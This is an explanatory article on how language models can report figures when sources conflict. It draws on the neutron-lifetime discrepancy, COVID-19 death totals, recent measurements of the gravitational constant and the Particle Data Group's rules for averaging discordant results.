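# How language models should report quantities when authoritative sources disagree

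## What it means for sources to disagree on a number

Trustworthy sources often publish different figures for the same quantity. When someone asks a language model for a population, a death toll or a physical constant on which sources differ, the model has to turn several figures into one answer. Physicists, medical statisticians and intelligence analysts faced the same problem long before language models existed, and their procedures are the best guide to what a good answer looks like.

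The average lifetime of a free neutron is a useful first example because careful measurements of it disagree. Outside an atomic nucleus, a neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after a little under 15 minutes on average. Experiments with neutron beams give an average of 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds, while experiments with magnetic bottles give 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds. Both figures come from CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026), which reports on a September 2025 workshop attended by representatives of all the running experiments. The difference of about 10 seconds is only a bit over 1 percent of the lifetime, but it is roughly five times the uncertainty in that difference.

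### Two ways to time a neutron

In a beam experiment, physicists send slow neutrons through a region of known size, then catch and count the protons that appear there as neutrons decay. They also measure how many neutrons the region holds at any moment. If it holds N neutrons and the mean lifetime is τ, N/τ decay each second. For example, using invented round numbers, if the region held 888,000 neutrons and 1,000 decayed each second, the lifetime would be 888 seconds.

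In a bottle experiment, physicists load a trap with neutrons slow enough for magnetic fields and gravity to hold, wait, and count the survivors. The number of survivors falls as N(t) = N(0)e^(−t/τ), where τ is the neutron's lifetime. At UCNτ, the Los Alamos trap behind the most precise result, the waits ranged from 20 to 1,550 seconds. Between the shortest wait and the longest, the two lifetimes in dispute, 877.8 and 888.1 seconds, would leave 17.5 and 17.9 percent of the neutrons, respectively.

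The two methods can err in opposite directions. A beam experiment that misses some protons overestimates the neutron's lifetime, and a bottle experiment that leaks neutrons underestimates it. Either error would make the beam lifetime longer than the bottle lifetime, as physicists observe. So would a decay that produces no proton, if about one neutron in a hundred decayed that way. Silagadze (2026), in *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays*, reviews the exotic explanations and finds none that has both survived the tests and convinced the field.

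Carelessness is also a poor explanation for the disagreement. The neutron count used to be the largest source of uncertainty in the main beam experiment, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Yue, Dewey and colleagues (2013), in *Improved Determination of the Neutron Lifetime*, checked the neutron counter against a second detector that absorbs the entire beam. The new calibration agreed with the old one and was five times as precise, and it raised the measured lifetime by 1.4 seconds, further from the bottle results. In a bottle experiment, Musedinovic, Blokland and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of the Free Neutron Lifetime in a Magneto-Gravitational Trap*, hid the true waiting times from their analysts until at least two of them agreed on each set of data. They later found that they had wrongly left out seven runs, reported the mistake, and put the runs back.

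The evidence leans towards the bottles. *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC* (Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2024) reports a beam experiment in Japan that counts electrons instead of protons. It got 877.2 seconds, though with an error of about 4 seconds. Silagadze adds that the standard theory of particle physics ties the lifetime to another measured constant, whose best value fits the bottle figure better. But nobody has found what went wrong in the proton-counting beams, if anything did. One possible cause is that protons lose their charge to stray gas before the detector can count them. Fuwa and colleagues describe this effect as negligible by current estimates, but the NIST team is still studying it in its present run, according to the outline of a workshop talk by Wietfeldt (2025), a physicist on the beam side.

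### Estimates, errors, intervals and calibration

The number 888.1 is a point estimate, a single number given as the best value of a quantity. The 2.0 after the ± sign is its standard error, the stated one-sigma uncertainty. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a measurement lands within one standard error of the truth about 68 percent of the time and within two about 95 percent of the time. To compare two independent estimates, physicists divide the difference by the combined error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors:

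(888.1 − 877.8) / √(2.0² + 0.3²) = 10.3 / 2.02 ≈ 5.1

An interval is a pair of limits with a stated chance of containing the true value. Going two standard errors either side of each estimate gives approximate 95 percent intervals of 884.1 to 892.1 seconds for the beams and 877.2 to 878.4 seconds for the magnetic bottles. These intervals are more than five seconds apart. Estimates are called discordant when they differ by more than their stated errors would explain, as these clearly do.

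A source's stated uncertainty may itself be unreliable. It is calibrated if the source's 90 percent intervals contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. Out of a hundred such intervals, about ten should miss. Forty misses would show that the intervals are too narrow, and no misses would suggest that they are too wide. Calibration can only be tested over many intervals, because a single interval either contains the true value or doesn't.

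Scientific measurements disagree more often than their stated errors imply. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories, and calculated how far apart each pair of measurements of the same quantity was. In particle physics, 2.4 percent of pairs differed by more than five combined standard errors, and in medicine 2.0 percent did. If the errors were normally distributed and correctly estimated, the share would be about 0.00006 percent. A gap that large usually points to an effect that somebody failed to allow for. Wietfeldt (2025), in *Neutron Lifetime Discrepancies*, argues that most experimenters in his own field estimate their statistical errors correctly but underestimate the systematic ones (those that more data won't shrink), sometimes by a lot.

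The same test applies to a language model that attaches an interval to its answer. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, since overtaken by newer ones, for population statistics with 95 percent intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. Models can also be underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 80.5 percent confidence on one set of wide ranges but were right 92.0 percent of the time.

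### How a correct quotation can mislead

The standard reference for figures like these is the Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles particle physics results. Its *n MEAN LIFE* currently gives the neutron's mean lifetime as 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds, an average of eight bottle measurements. Just above the number, the group explains that it left out the one beam measurement of comparable precision, and that including it would give 878.6 ± 0.6 seconds.

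The Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of the neutron (n)*, a short lookup table, lists the group's 2024 value for the mean life, 878.4 ± 0.5 seconds. A note says that the error has been enlarged by a factor of 1.8, but the entry does not mention beam measurements. A student or a model that copies this entry has made no mistake, since the source is excellent and the digits are right. Yet the reader will think that physicists know the lifetime to within a second or so, when a serious body of measurements gives a value almost ten seconds higher. The stated error is more misleading than the point estimate, which may well be close to the truth.

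An official average can also change over time by much more than its stated error. In the group's 2010 edition, Nakamura (2010), the average was 885.7 ± 0.8 seconds. Today's value is lower by about nine of those standard errors. The 2010 editors excluded one new bottle result because it was so far from the rest, and they wrote that their own average "must be suspect" until someone understood the disagreement. Anyone who quoted the average in 2010 without that warning left out the more reliable part of what the editors had written.

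An answer that mentions the gap can still overstate how settled its size is. Silagadze gives it as 4.6 standard errors, comparing the beams with bottles of every kind. Wietfeldt gets 5.1 by using magnetic bottles alone, and lists bottles with material walls separately at 880.1 ± 0.48, which is four standard errors from the magnetic figure. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026), a cosmology paper, gets 6 by using a slightly different beam average with a smaller error. Fuwa and colleagues get 4.0 by adding their electron-counting result to the beam side. These figures differ because of choices about which experiments belong together, not because anyone miscalculated.

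### Where a model gets its figures

A language model can find a number in two places. One is its memory, which is what it learned when the training process adjusted its internal settings until it could predict a huge body of text. The model tends to retain a figure that appeared often in that text better than a rare one, and it may reproduce the figure without any reliable link to the document, year or method behind it.

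Retrieved sources are documents given to the model while it answers, usually by a search. The text around a retrieved figure can show who published it and what qualifications they attached, provided the search returned that part of the page.

A model's training data can contain conflicting figures. For the neutron lifetime, it may include several official averages from the same group: 885.7 seconds from 2010, 880.2 ± 1.0 from the 2017 update (Patrignani (2017)), 879.4 ± 0.6 from Zyla (2020), and the current 878.3. The 2017 average includes beam results and the 2020 average excludes them, so the differences reflect both new evidence and the editors' choice of which results to average. The training data also contains many articles about the disagreement between measurement methods. A model may therefore be able to describe this disagreement and still give 879.4 when someone asks for the lifetime,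 because the question looks like a request for a single number.

When a model retrieves sources, whether it sees the disagreement depends on which page the search returns. The short properties table gives no sign of a dispute, while the full listing includes a warning with the value. A page from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, home of the UCNτ trap, gives the updated lifetime as 877.83 seconds and discusses the rival method further down, where a short search extract might not reach. If the search returns a page from each side, the conflict is obvious. A retrieved figure can also conflict with the one in the model's memory simply because one of them is older. Searching is not guaranteed to help. In a small side experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web access made two of four models significantly less accurate and none significantly more accurate.

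### The possible responses

A model that has both figures for the neutron lifetime can choose one and answer "878 seconds". The reader gets a short answer that can be used directly in a calculation and that a named group of experimenters will defend. But the reader gets no hint that the other figure exists, and so loses the chance to be cautious. The people who used 885.7 seconds in 2010 were in that position.

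Pooling combines several estimates into one by a stated rule, using all the evidence. When sources differ only by chance, a pooled figure is usually better than any single estimate. For the neutron lifetime, the result depends heavily on the rule. The plain midpoint is 883.0 seconds, which neither method supports. Weighting each figure by the inverse square of its error gives 878.0 ± 0.3 seconds. The beam measurements barely affect this result, and its error is no larger than that of the bottle measurements alone, even though the two methods contradict each other.

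A range, such as "between 877 and 890 seconds", avoids false precision and gives the reader a low and a high case to work with. But it hides the fact that the measurements fall into two clusters. Someone who sees only the range has no reason to think 878 more likely than 884, and may mistake the range for the uncertainty interval of a single study.

Reporting the figures separately preserves the most information, because the reader learns both values, which method produced each, and that the conflict is unresolved. But it takes longer to read, and someone who needs one number for a calculation still doesn't have it. Two figures side by side can also look equally reliable, even though the beam average has nearly seven times the error of the magnetic-bottle average.

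These responses can be mixed. An answer might lead with 878 seconds and add that beam experiments give about 888. This surfaces the disagreement, meaning it tells the reader that sources differ, what their figures are and, where known, why they differ. An answer that gives 878 as though no other figure existed hides the disagreement. For some questions, the sources agree at the precision the reader needs. The two averages are 14.6 and 14.8 minutes, so "a little under 15 minutes" is correct on either method for someone who only wants to know roughly how long a neutron lasts.

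## Checking what each figure measures and where it came from

The beam and bottle measurements of the neutron's lifetime conflict. Both groups are measuring the same property of the same particle, in the same unit, and both stand by their results. Other pairs of figures only appear to conflict. One may cover a longer period than the other, come from an abandoned draft, or contain a typing mistake, and averaging the two would not give a useful answer. So before a model combines figures, it should check whether they share a definition, a date, a population or place, and a unit. Then it should check whether each is a count or an estimate, whether it is still current, and whether the publisher copied it correctly. This order saves work because two figures that measure different things can both be right, in which case there is little need to check which is newer.

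### Two death tolls for one pandemic

Someone who asks how many people died of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 can find two official totals. Countries reported about 5.4 million deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. The reported total is far below that range. The estimate appears in PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), a WHO press release on the site of its office for the Americas.

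The two totals measure different things. The 5.4 million are deaths that countries attributed directly to the disease. The 14.9 million is excess mortality, which UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022) defines as the number of deaths that occurred minus the number expected. According to the same article, it includes people with other illnesses who died because they couldn't get care. The total also falls when the pandemic prevents deaths. CIDRAP's *WHO notes 15 million excess deaths over 2 COVID years* reports that the WHO allowed for the road and workplace deaths that didn't happen during restrictions. The gap between the totals therefore mixes several effects, and it would be wrong to call it 9.5 million uncounted COVID deaths. A word beside the number, such as "reported", "confirmed", "excess" or "associated with", usually signals a difference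 in definition. A model should keep that word with the figure, and give both figures if the question could mean either.

Figures that share a definition can still cover different periods. UN News described the estimate as 9.5 million above the deaths reported "so far", which implies 5.4 million reported deaths. CIDRAP noted that the WHO's dashboard showed 6.24 million on the same day in May 2022, so the 5.4 million must be the count up to the end of 2021. Subtracting the dashboard figure instead gives a gap of 8.7 million, but this compares 28 months of reported deaths with 24 months of excess deaths. Such mismatches usually involve running totals, so a model should check whether the publication date is later than the period the number covers, and name that period in its answer.

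A place name can also get lost between a headline and the sentence that gives the number. The WHO's estimate of "more than 4 million" missed deaths is for India alone, with a range of 3.3 to 6.5 million, according to WHYY's *WHO: Nearly 15 million deaths associated with COVID-19*. That same week the Indian government published a much smaller figure, 474,806 more deaths in 2020 than in the year before. It didn't release figures for 2021, when the delta variant killed many thousands, so the two numbers cover different periods. An answer should give each figure with its country and years. Some disagreement would remain because India also disputes the WHO's method, and a model should report that part as a real dispute.

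A difference in units tends to show up in the ratio of two figures. A ratio near 1.6 suggests miles and kilometres, and one near 1.1 suggests metric tons and US short tons. An exact power of ten may also indicate different units. For example, the gravitational constant is about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in metres, kilograms and seconds, but 6.67 × 10⁻⁸ in centimetres, grams and seconds. A model should convert both figures to the unit the reader wants and, if they then agree, give one number.

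India's 474,806 is the difference between two counts and has no range, while the WHO's estimate is rounded and has one. Officials can only count deaths that somebody recorded, but the exact digits can make the count seem more reliable than the estimate. A missing error can also distort a calculation. If a program weights each figure by the inverse square of its error and reads a blank as zero, the count gets infinite weight and the estimate gets none. A model can write "countries reported" for a count and "the WHO estimates", with the range, for an estimate.

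A good answer to the original question could be: "Countries reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021. The WHO estimates that about 14.9 million more people died in those years than would have been expected without the pandemic (range 13.3 to 16.6 million), including deaths the pandemic caused indirectly." Averaging the two totals would give about 10 million, which is not an estimate of either quantity, and adding them would count most of the reported deaths twice.

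### An official record and a published paper

In 2026 physicists at NIST published a measurement of the gravitational constant, G, which sets the gravitational force F = Gm₁m₂/r² between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. The team used a torsion balance, in which heavy masses pull on lighter hanging ones and twist the thin strip that holds them. The balance came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France, where an earlier team had used it to get an unusually high value. Values of G below are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

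NIST's publication record for *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020. But NIST's press release gives 6.67387, and Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* also gives 6.67387, with an error of 0.00038. The record and the press release list the same title and journal identifier, so they refer to the same paper.

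The published value is 6.67387 ± 0.00038. The record most likely preserves the abstract of an earlier draft, because the stated error grew as the work went on. *Activities of Working Group 13 “Newtonian Constant of Gravitation, G”* (Rothleitner and Schlamminger, 2025) gives a preliminary error of 24.1 parts per million (ppm) for the result that Schlamminger presented in 2024. The error in the record is 30 ppm, and the published error is 57 ppm. The record also names eight authors, while the release names nine. The added author is Possolo, who wrote *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) with Schlamminger and others. "Dark uncertainty" is error that nobody has identified but that must exist, because results scatter more than their stated errors allow. In Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* (2026), the astrophysicist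 Ethan Siegel quotes the NIST team as explaining that it enlarged its error to include the dark uncertainty in its own data.

The team measured G with copper masses and with sapphire ones, each time both by letting the balance twist freely and by applying a voltage to hold it still. Kumar (2026) lists the four results from the published paper in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*. With the voltage on, copper gave 6.673642 and sapphire gave 6.672637. These differ by 0.015 percent, or about 3.4 times their combined error if the two are independent. NIST's release calls the results for the two materials "virtually identical".

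Most likely, the team redid its statistics late, which raised the value slightly and nearly doubled the error, and nobody replaced the abstract in the database. NIST edited the record on 2 May 2026, more than two weeks after publication, but the old number stayed.

The two versions differ by only about half the published error, so for most purposes either value of G will do. The choice matters far more when someone asks whether NIST confirmed the French result, which Kumar gives as 6.67554 ± 0.00016. Treating the two laboratories' errors as independent, the record's figures and the published figures give, in turn:

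(6.67554 − 6.67366) / √(0.00020² + 0.00016²) ≈ 7.3

(6.67554 − 6.67387) / √(0.00038² + 0.00016²) ≈ 4.1

A model that relied on NIST's database record would report a much sharper contradiction than the team published, even though it is normally sensible to trust the database of the laboratory that did the work over a news site. Two different values under the same team and title are a sign that one has been superseded. The answer should then give the current value, 6.67387 ± 0.00038. It helps to add that NIST's database still lists 6.67366 if the reader is likely to come across that figure.

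### Slips in copying

The NIST record also contains a mistake that an old draft doesn't explain. It gives the relative error as 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, but 0.00020 divided by 6.67366 is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. One wrong digit in the exponent makes the experiment look ten times as precise as it was. Scientists often publish a value, its error and the ratio of the two. Any two of these determine the third, so a model can check the copied figures with one division.

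The same check works on the University of Birmingham's *Measurement of "G"*, a page by physicists who designed the French balance. It gives their 2001 result as 6.667559(67), with a relative accuracy of 41 ppm. The digits in brackets are the error in the last digits, here 0.000067, which is 10 ppm, not 41. A review article, *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant*, gives the result as 6.67559 ± 0.00027, or 40 ppm. The page's value has an extra 6, which lowers it by 0.12 percent, about twelve times the spread that Rothleitner and Schlamminger report among modern measurements. An answer should use the correct figure and mention the misprint only to a reader who has quoted it.

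Sometimes a writer copies a number correctly but attaches it to the wrong thing. Live Science's *Why can't we figure out how strong gravity is?* reports that the 2026 experiment used 13 tons of mercury. The mercury appears to have been used in an older experiment, the subject of *Reflections on a Measurement of the Gravitational Constant Using a Beam Balance* (2014). Checking the arithmetic won't catch this kind of error, but checking the scale might. The heaviest masses on the original French balance weighed about 12 kilograms each, according to the Birmingham page, far less than 13 tons.

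### Ten pages, one measurement

A search for the new value of G turns up ten pages that agree. Four are NIST's release and the articles by Refractor, Live Science and Siegel. The trade magazine Quality Digest reprinted NIST's text, and SciTechDaily's *The Most Elusive Number in Physics Just Got Even More Mysterious* (2026) is a reworded version with NIST in the byline. Other journalists did their own reporting. Science News quoted a physicist from outside the team in *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*, and Scientific American quoted the leader of the French work in *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*. Schlamminger spoke to both Hunt, for *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G*, and The Debrief, for *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*. Some of these pages are independent sources on what physicists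 think of the result, but all ten count as one source for the value of G because only one team made the new measurement.

To trace a figure, a model should follow each page to the source it credits until it reaches the people who measured, counted or calculated the figure. Bylines and links to papers often make this easy. If a page credits nobody, an unusual detail it shares with another source can show where its text came from. A shared mistake is the best evidence, because two people working separately rarely make the same one.

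For example, NIST's release on G gives the new value as 0.0235 percent below the French one, and Science News, Hunt, Refractor, Live Science and The Debrief all repeat that percentage. But 6.67554 − 6.67387 is 0.00167, which is 0.0250 percent of the French value. Siegel's article correctly has 0.025 percent. For 0.0235 to be right, the French value would have to be about 6.67544. The NIST team may have used some other version of the French figure, but none of the articles gives one. Six organisations therefore published a percentage that rests on one team's statement and that the team's own numbers don't support. The error is harmless here, but it went uncorrected through five repetitions, even though anyone with a calculator could have found it in seconds.

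Separate measurements can also share a flaw. The French team measured G twice, rebuilding most of the apparatus in between, and got 6.67559 and then 6.67554. But when NIST took over the second balance, it got a value lower by about four times the combined error. Schlamminger told The Debrief that his team had found a small false twist, caused by leftover gas and a slight temperature difference, that the French team had left out of its error estimate. He doubted that it explained the whole gap.

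The NIST team's abstract describes the new work as an "independent verification", while Kumar argues that it isn't an independent replication because the balance is the same. The team did work in a different laboratory, rewrite the software and replace some parts. A colleague also altered the recorded weights of some of the masses by a secret amount, so that Schlamminger couldn't steer his result towards the French one. But a fault in the basic design could still affect all three results, so an answer that lists them should mention that they come from one line of apparatus.

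### What copies do to an average

When n independent results each have a standard error σ, their average has an error of σ/√n. The error shrinks because some results are too high and others too low, and these mistakes partly cancel. Copies all have the same mistake, so nothing cancels. If a program took the ten pages for ten experiments, it would shrink NIST's error from 0.00038 to

0.00038 / √10 ≈ 0.00012

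The gap between NIST and the French team would grow from 4.1 combined errors to 8.3, although nobody had measured anything new.

Most real cases lie somewhere between copies and independent results. If the errors of any two results have a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for copies, the error of the average is

σ √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With ρ = 0 this is σ/√n, and with ρ = 1 it stays at σ however many results there are. With ρ = 0.5, ten results reduce the error only to 0.74σ, and a million only to about 0.71σ. Kumar therefore treats NIST's four results as a single measurement, because they share a balance, a suspension and a calibration. Averaging them as though they were independent, with each weighted by the inverse square of its error, would give 6.67356 ± 0.00011. The published error is about three and a half times as large, because the team had to allow for both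 the shared equipment and the scatter.

When sources disagree, copies also move the average towards the most repeated figure. If a search returned ten articles quoting the beam figure for the neutron lifetime and one quoting the magnetic-bottle figure, and a program counted each article as a separate experiment, the weighted average would be 879.7 ± 0.3 seconds instead of 878.0. Repeated reporting of the beam figure would have shifted the average by more than five times its stated error.

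### Why a model's memory is not another witness

When a model retrieves a page that gives the same figure for G as its memory, the match may not confirm the figure. The model's training data may well have included that page, the press release behind it, or a dozen articles based on the release. In that case, its memory is one more copy, and the hardest one to trace. Asking the model ten times doesn't help, since all ten answers come from the same memory. Asking several models helps less than it seems to, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. In the formula above, ρ would be close to 1.

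Memory is still useful for catching mistakes. A model trained on thousands of documents that give G has good reason to question 6.667559, even if a respected university published it. The model should then look for the original paper and rely on what it finds there.

If a model's memory and a retrieved page disagree, it helps to check the date first. A model whose training ended before April 2026 can't have learned NIST's published result, so an older value in its memory isn't evidence against the new one. The model should give the retrieved figure with its date and leave its memory out when reporting how many sources agree.

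## How physics data groups average results that do not agree

If two figures pass all these checks and still differ, the disagreement is real. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* describes a routine for this situation. The editors choose the results worth averaging, weight them by precision, and test whether they scatter more than expected from their errors. If they do, the editors enlarge the error of the average. The arithmetic is simple enough that a language model, or a reader with a calculator, can repeat it for the neutron lifetime and get the group's official value.

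These rules come from the 2024 edition. The contents page of the newest edition, the Particle Data Group's *Reviews, Tables & Plots* (2026), marks the introduction as revised. But the group's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026) mentions no change to the averaging rules, and the 2024 rules reproduce the current neutron average to the last digit.

### Choosing the results

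The Particle Data Group lists 30 measurements of the neutron lifetime, going back to 1972, and averages eight of them. The editors may leave a result out because a later one replaces it, it depends on another result in the list, it has no stated error, they doubt an assumption behind it, or they have much better data. With few exceptions, they ignore preprints and conference reports. They can also drop a result that clearly conflicts with others they consider more reliable, and they admit that their criterion for this "sometimes is quite subjective".

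Most of the omitted neutron results were left out for simple reasons. The Los Alamos team's 2021 figure is omitted because its 2025 figure includes the same data plus newer runs, and averaging both would count some neutrons twice. Experimenters withdrew two of the results, including a 1980 value of 937 ± 18 seconds. An 887-second figure comes from neutrons escaping the Moon, and its error is about 50 times that of the best bottle result. One team reworked the corrections to its 2000 result and in 2012 lowered it from 885.4 to 881.6 seconds, a drop almost four times the standard error it had originally stated.

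A weighted average treats errors as independent, so the editors try to pick results with as little shared error as possible. When several results have an identical systematic error, the editors average them using only their separate errors, then include the shared error in the final uncertainty, since averaging doesn't reduce it.

### The weighted mean and χ²

Each result x gets a weight w = 1/σ², where σ is its error, so halving the error quadruples the weight. The average and its error are

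x̄ = Σwx / Σw

error of x̄ = 1 / √(Σw)

The table applies this to the eight bottle results, in order of lifetime. Each error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the team's statistical and systematic errors. Where a team gives different upward and downward errors, the table uses the one in the direction of the average.

| Experiment and year | Lifetime (s) | Error (s) | Share of weight | Contribution to χ² |
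|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos magnetic trap, 2018 | 877.7 | 0.80 | 9% | 0.7 |
| Los Alamos magnetic trap, 2025 | 877.82 | 0.30 | 65% | 3.1 |
| Another magnetic trap, 2018 | 878.3 | 1.89 | 2% | 0.0 |
| Gravitational trap, 2005 | 878.5 | 0.76 | 10% | 0.0 |
| Double bottle, 2015 | 880.2 | 1.20 | 4% | 2.4 |
| Material bottle, 2010 | 880.7 | 1.77 | 2% | 1.8 |
| Gravitational trap, 2018 | 881.5 | 0.92 | 7% | 11.7 |
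| Material bottle, 2012 | 882.5 | 2.05 | 1% | 4.1 |

The average comes to 878.35 seconds, with an error of 0.24. That error depends only on the errors the teams stated. It would be the same if all eight results were identical or if they were a minute apart, so the editors need a separate test of whether the results agree. They use χ² (chi-squared), which adds up the squared distance of each result from the average, measured in that result's own errors:

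χ² = Σ [(x − x̄) / σ]²

If the stated errors are right, χ² should be near N − 1, where N is the number of results. The 1 is subtracted because the average was fitted to the same data. For the neutron, χ² is 23.8, when it should be about 7. The previous year's listing, Particle Data Group (2025), had almost the same data and a χ² of 23.3. It gives a 0.15 percent probability of so much scatter arising by chance.

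Half of the total χ² comes from the 2018 gravitational trap, which is 3.4 of its own standard errors above the average. But the results also differ by type of bottle, with all five material-walled bottles giving higher values than all three magnetic traps, although the 2005 gravitational trap is nearly tied with the highest magnetic trap. The gap between the two types accounts for about two-thirds of χ². So even without the beam experiments, the official average combines two groups of measurements that disagree.

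### The scale factor

If χ²/(N − 1) is 1 or less, and the editors know of no problem with the data, they accept the average as it is. If the ratio is above 1 but not greatly so, they multiply the error of the average by the scale factor

S = √[χ² / (N − 1)]

For the neutron lifetime, the scale factor is S = √(23.8/7) ≈ 1.84, which increases the uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.24 × 1.84 ≈ 0.44 seconds. After rounding, the published value is 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds, with a scale factor of 1.8.

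The editors reason that a large χ² probably means at least one team underestimated its error. Since they don't know which, they assume every team did so by the same factor, S. Multiplying all the errors by S reduces χ² to exactly N − 1. It doesn't change the relative weights, so the average stays the same. Anyone who wants the original error on the average can divide the published one by S.

A scale factor (S) well above 1 means that the experiments disagree, even if nothing else on the page indicates it. A language model that copies "878.3 ± 0.4" without the 1.8 omits that information. Changes in S also show whether a field is resolving its disagreements. The error of the neutron lifetime average fell from 1.0 second in the 2017 listing to 0.6 in 2020 and 0.4 now, while S went from 1.9 to 1.6 and back up to 1.8, so the measurements have become more precise without agreeing much better.

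### What happens to the beam result

The editors don't explain in the listing why their average leaves out the main beam measurement, 887.7 seconds with a combined error of 2.25 seconds. They note that the eight results they use all come from very slow, trapped neutrons, and they cite a 2018 paper on the disagreement. Their general rule about results that conflict with more reliable ones would cover the omission, but they don't invoke it here.

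The note above the average seems to be out of date. It gives 878.6 ± 0.6, with S = 2.2, when the beam measurement is included. The same sentence appeared in the 2025 listing, before the newest Los Alamos result was added to the average, and the older inputs give exactly those values. With the current inputs, the nine results including the beam measurement average 878.5 ± 0.5, with S = 2.3. The beam measurement has only about 1 percent of the weight, so it hardly changes the average, but it contributes 17 of the total χ² of 41.

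Even this small increase in the error may disappear. When experiments differ widely in precision, the editors calculate S only from those with errors below a cut-off of 3√N times the unscaled error of the average, because imprecise experiments can add a lot to χ² and obscure how well the precise ones agree. For the nine results the cut-off is 2.15 seconds, just under the beam result's error of 2.25 seconds. Applied strictly, the rule excludes the beam result from S, and the average becomes 878.5 ± 0.4 seconds. With the older data the cut-off was 2.40 seconds, so the beam result was included.

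By making its own measurement more precise, the Los Alamos team caused the most contradictory result to be excluded from the test for contradiction, even though nothing about the beam experiment had changed. To judge whether an average combines conflicting results, a model should therefore look at the individual results, not just S.

### Two values far apart

Suppose there are only two results, 878 ± 1 and 888 ± 1 seconds. Their average is 883, with an unscaled error of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Each result is 5 seconds from the average, or five times its own error, so χ² = 25 + 25 = 50. The scale factor is S = √(χ²/(N − 1)) = √(50/1) ≈ 7.1, and the scaled error is 0.71 × 7.1 ≈ 5, which gives 883 ± 5 seconds.

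The error on the average is exactly half the gap between the two results, and it would still be 5 if each team had stated an error of 0.1 instead of 1. When two equally precise results disagree badly, their stated errors no longer affect the error on the average. The width of the resulting range is sensible because it reaches both values, but neither experiment supports the value at its centre.

With more results on each side, the rule works less well. Ten results at 878 ± 1 and ten at 888 ± 1 also average 883, but now the unscaled error is 0.22, S is 5.1, and the scaled error is only 1.1. Both groups are then more than four scaled errors from the average. Cyburt, in *Primordial Nucleosynthesis for the New Cosmology*, points out that the scale factor doesn't cancel the shrinking of the error as data accumulate. In such cases he proposes multiplying the unscaled error by √χ² instead of √[χ²/(N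 − 1)], which gives 883 ± 5 again. That is safer when two groups of results disagree, but too cautious when results differ only by chance, because the error then no longer shrinks as good measurements are added.

Unequal errors cause a different problem. The beam and magnetic-bottle averages, 888.1 ± 2.0 and 877.8 ± 0.3, combine to 878.0 with a scaled error of 1.5. The scaled error is five times the unscaled one, yet the beam average is still almost seven scaled errors from the combined value. The cut-off would exclude the beam average here and leave only one result, which is too few to calculate S.

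### Ideograms, ranges and missing averages

For disagreements of this kind, the Particle Data Group also prints a plot called an ideogram. Each result appears as a bell curve centred on its value, with a width equal to its error σ and an area proportional to 1/σ. The editors add the curves together. They include the plot if at least three results pass the cut-off and χ²/(N − 1) exceeds 1.25, where N is the number of results that pass.

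The combined curve, or ideogram, for the eight neutron lifetime results has a tall, narrow peak near 878 seconds and a low second hump near 881, which a single number with an error can't show. The editors take no figures from ideograms and leave readers to judge whether one result is out of line or the data split into groups. A model can get much of the same information by sorting the results and looking for gaps.

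If χ²/(N − 1) is very large, the editors may decline to use the average, or they may keep it and replace the calculated error with an educated guess that allows for known problems. They set no threshold for "very large", but the neutron's ratio of 3.4 evidently doesn't qualify. For some short-lived particles related to the proton, different analyses of the same data give different masses. In these cases, the editors often give only a range that they think probably includes the true value.

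A label beside each number shows how the group got it. "Our average" means a weighted average of selected data, and "our fit" means the group solved for several related quantities at once. "Our estimate" means the group judged the value from the observed range without a formal statistical procedure. If someone copies an estimate without its label, readers may mistake it for a calculated average, so a model should keep the label or explain it.

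### The gravitational constant

CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for the fundamental constants, faces worse disagreement over the gravitational constant. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) averages 16 measurements dating from 1982 to 2018 to get 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². The French result from 2014 is 7.75 of its own standard errors above that average, and a 2018 result from the American laboratory JILA is 6.80 of its own standard errors below it.

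CODATA requires every result to be within two standard errors of the average. The committee therefore multiplied all 16 errors by 3.9, which puts the French result 7.75/3.9 ≈ 1.99 standard errors from the average. As with the scale factor, the average does not change, but its error grows from about 0.00004 to 0.00015.

According to Kumar, the Particle Data Group's formula gives a factor of 3.6 on the same data, so the choice of rule makes little difference here. It can matter for other data, because CODATA's factor depends on the single worst result, while the Particle Data Group's factor, S, depends on the total scatter. If 99 results scattered as expected and one was off by eight times its error, CODATA would multiply the errors by 4 and the Particle Data Group by about 1.3.

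The two groups also differ in which results they exclude. Six of the 16 measurements each contribute less than 1 percent to the average. CODATA dropped such results in some past adjustments, but kept them this time because the 16 measurements disagree so much that it wanted the recommended value to reflect all of them.

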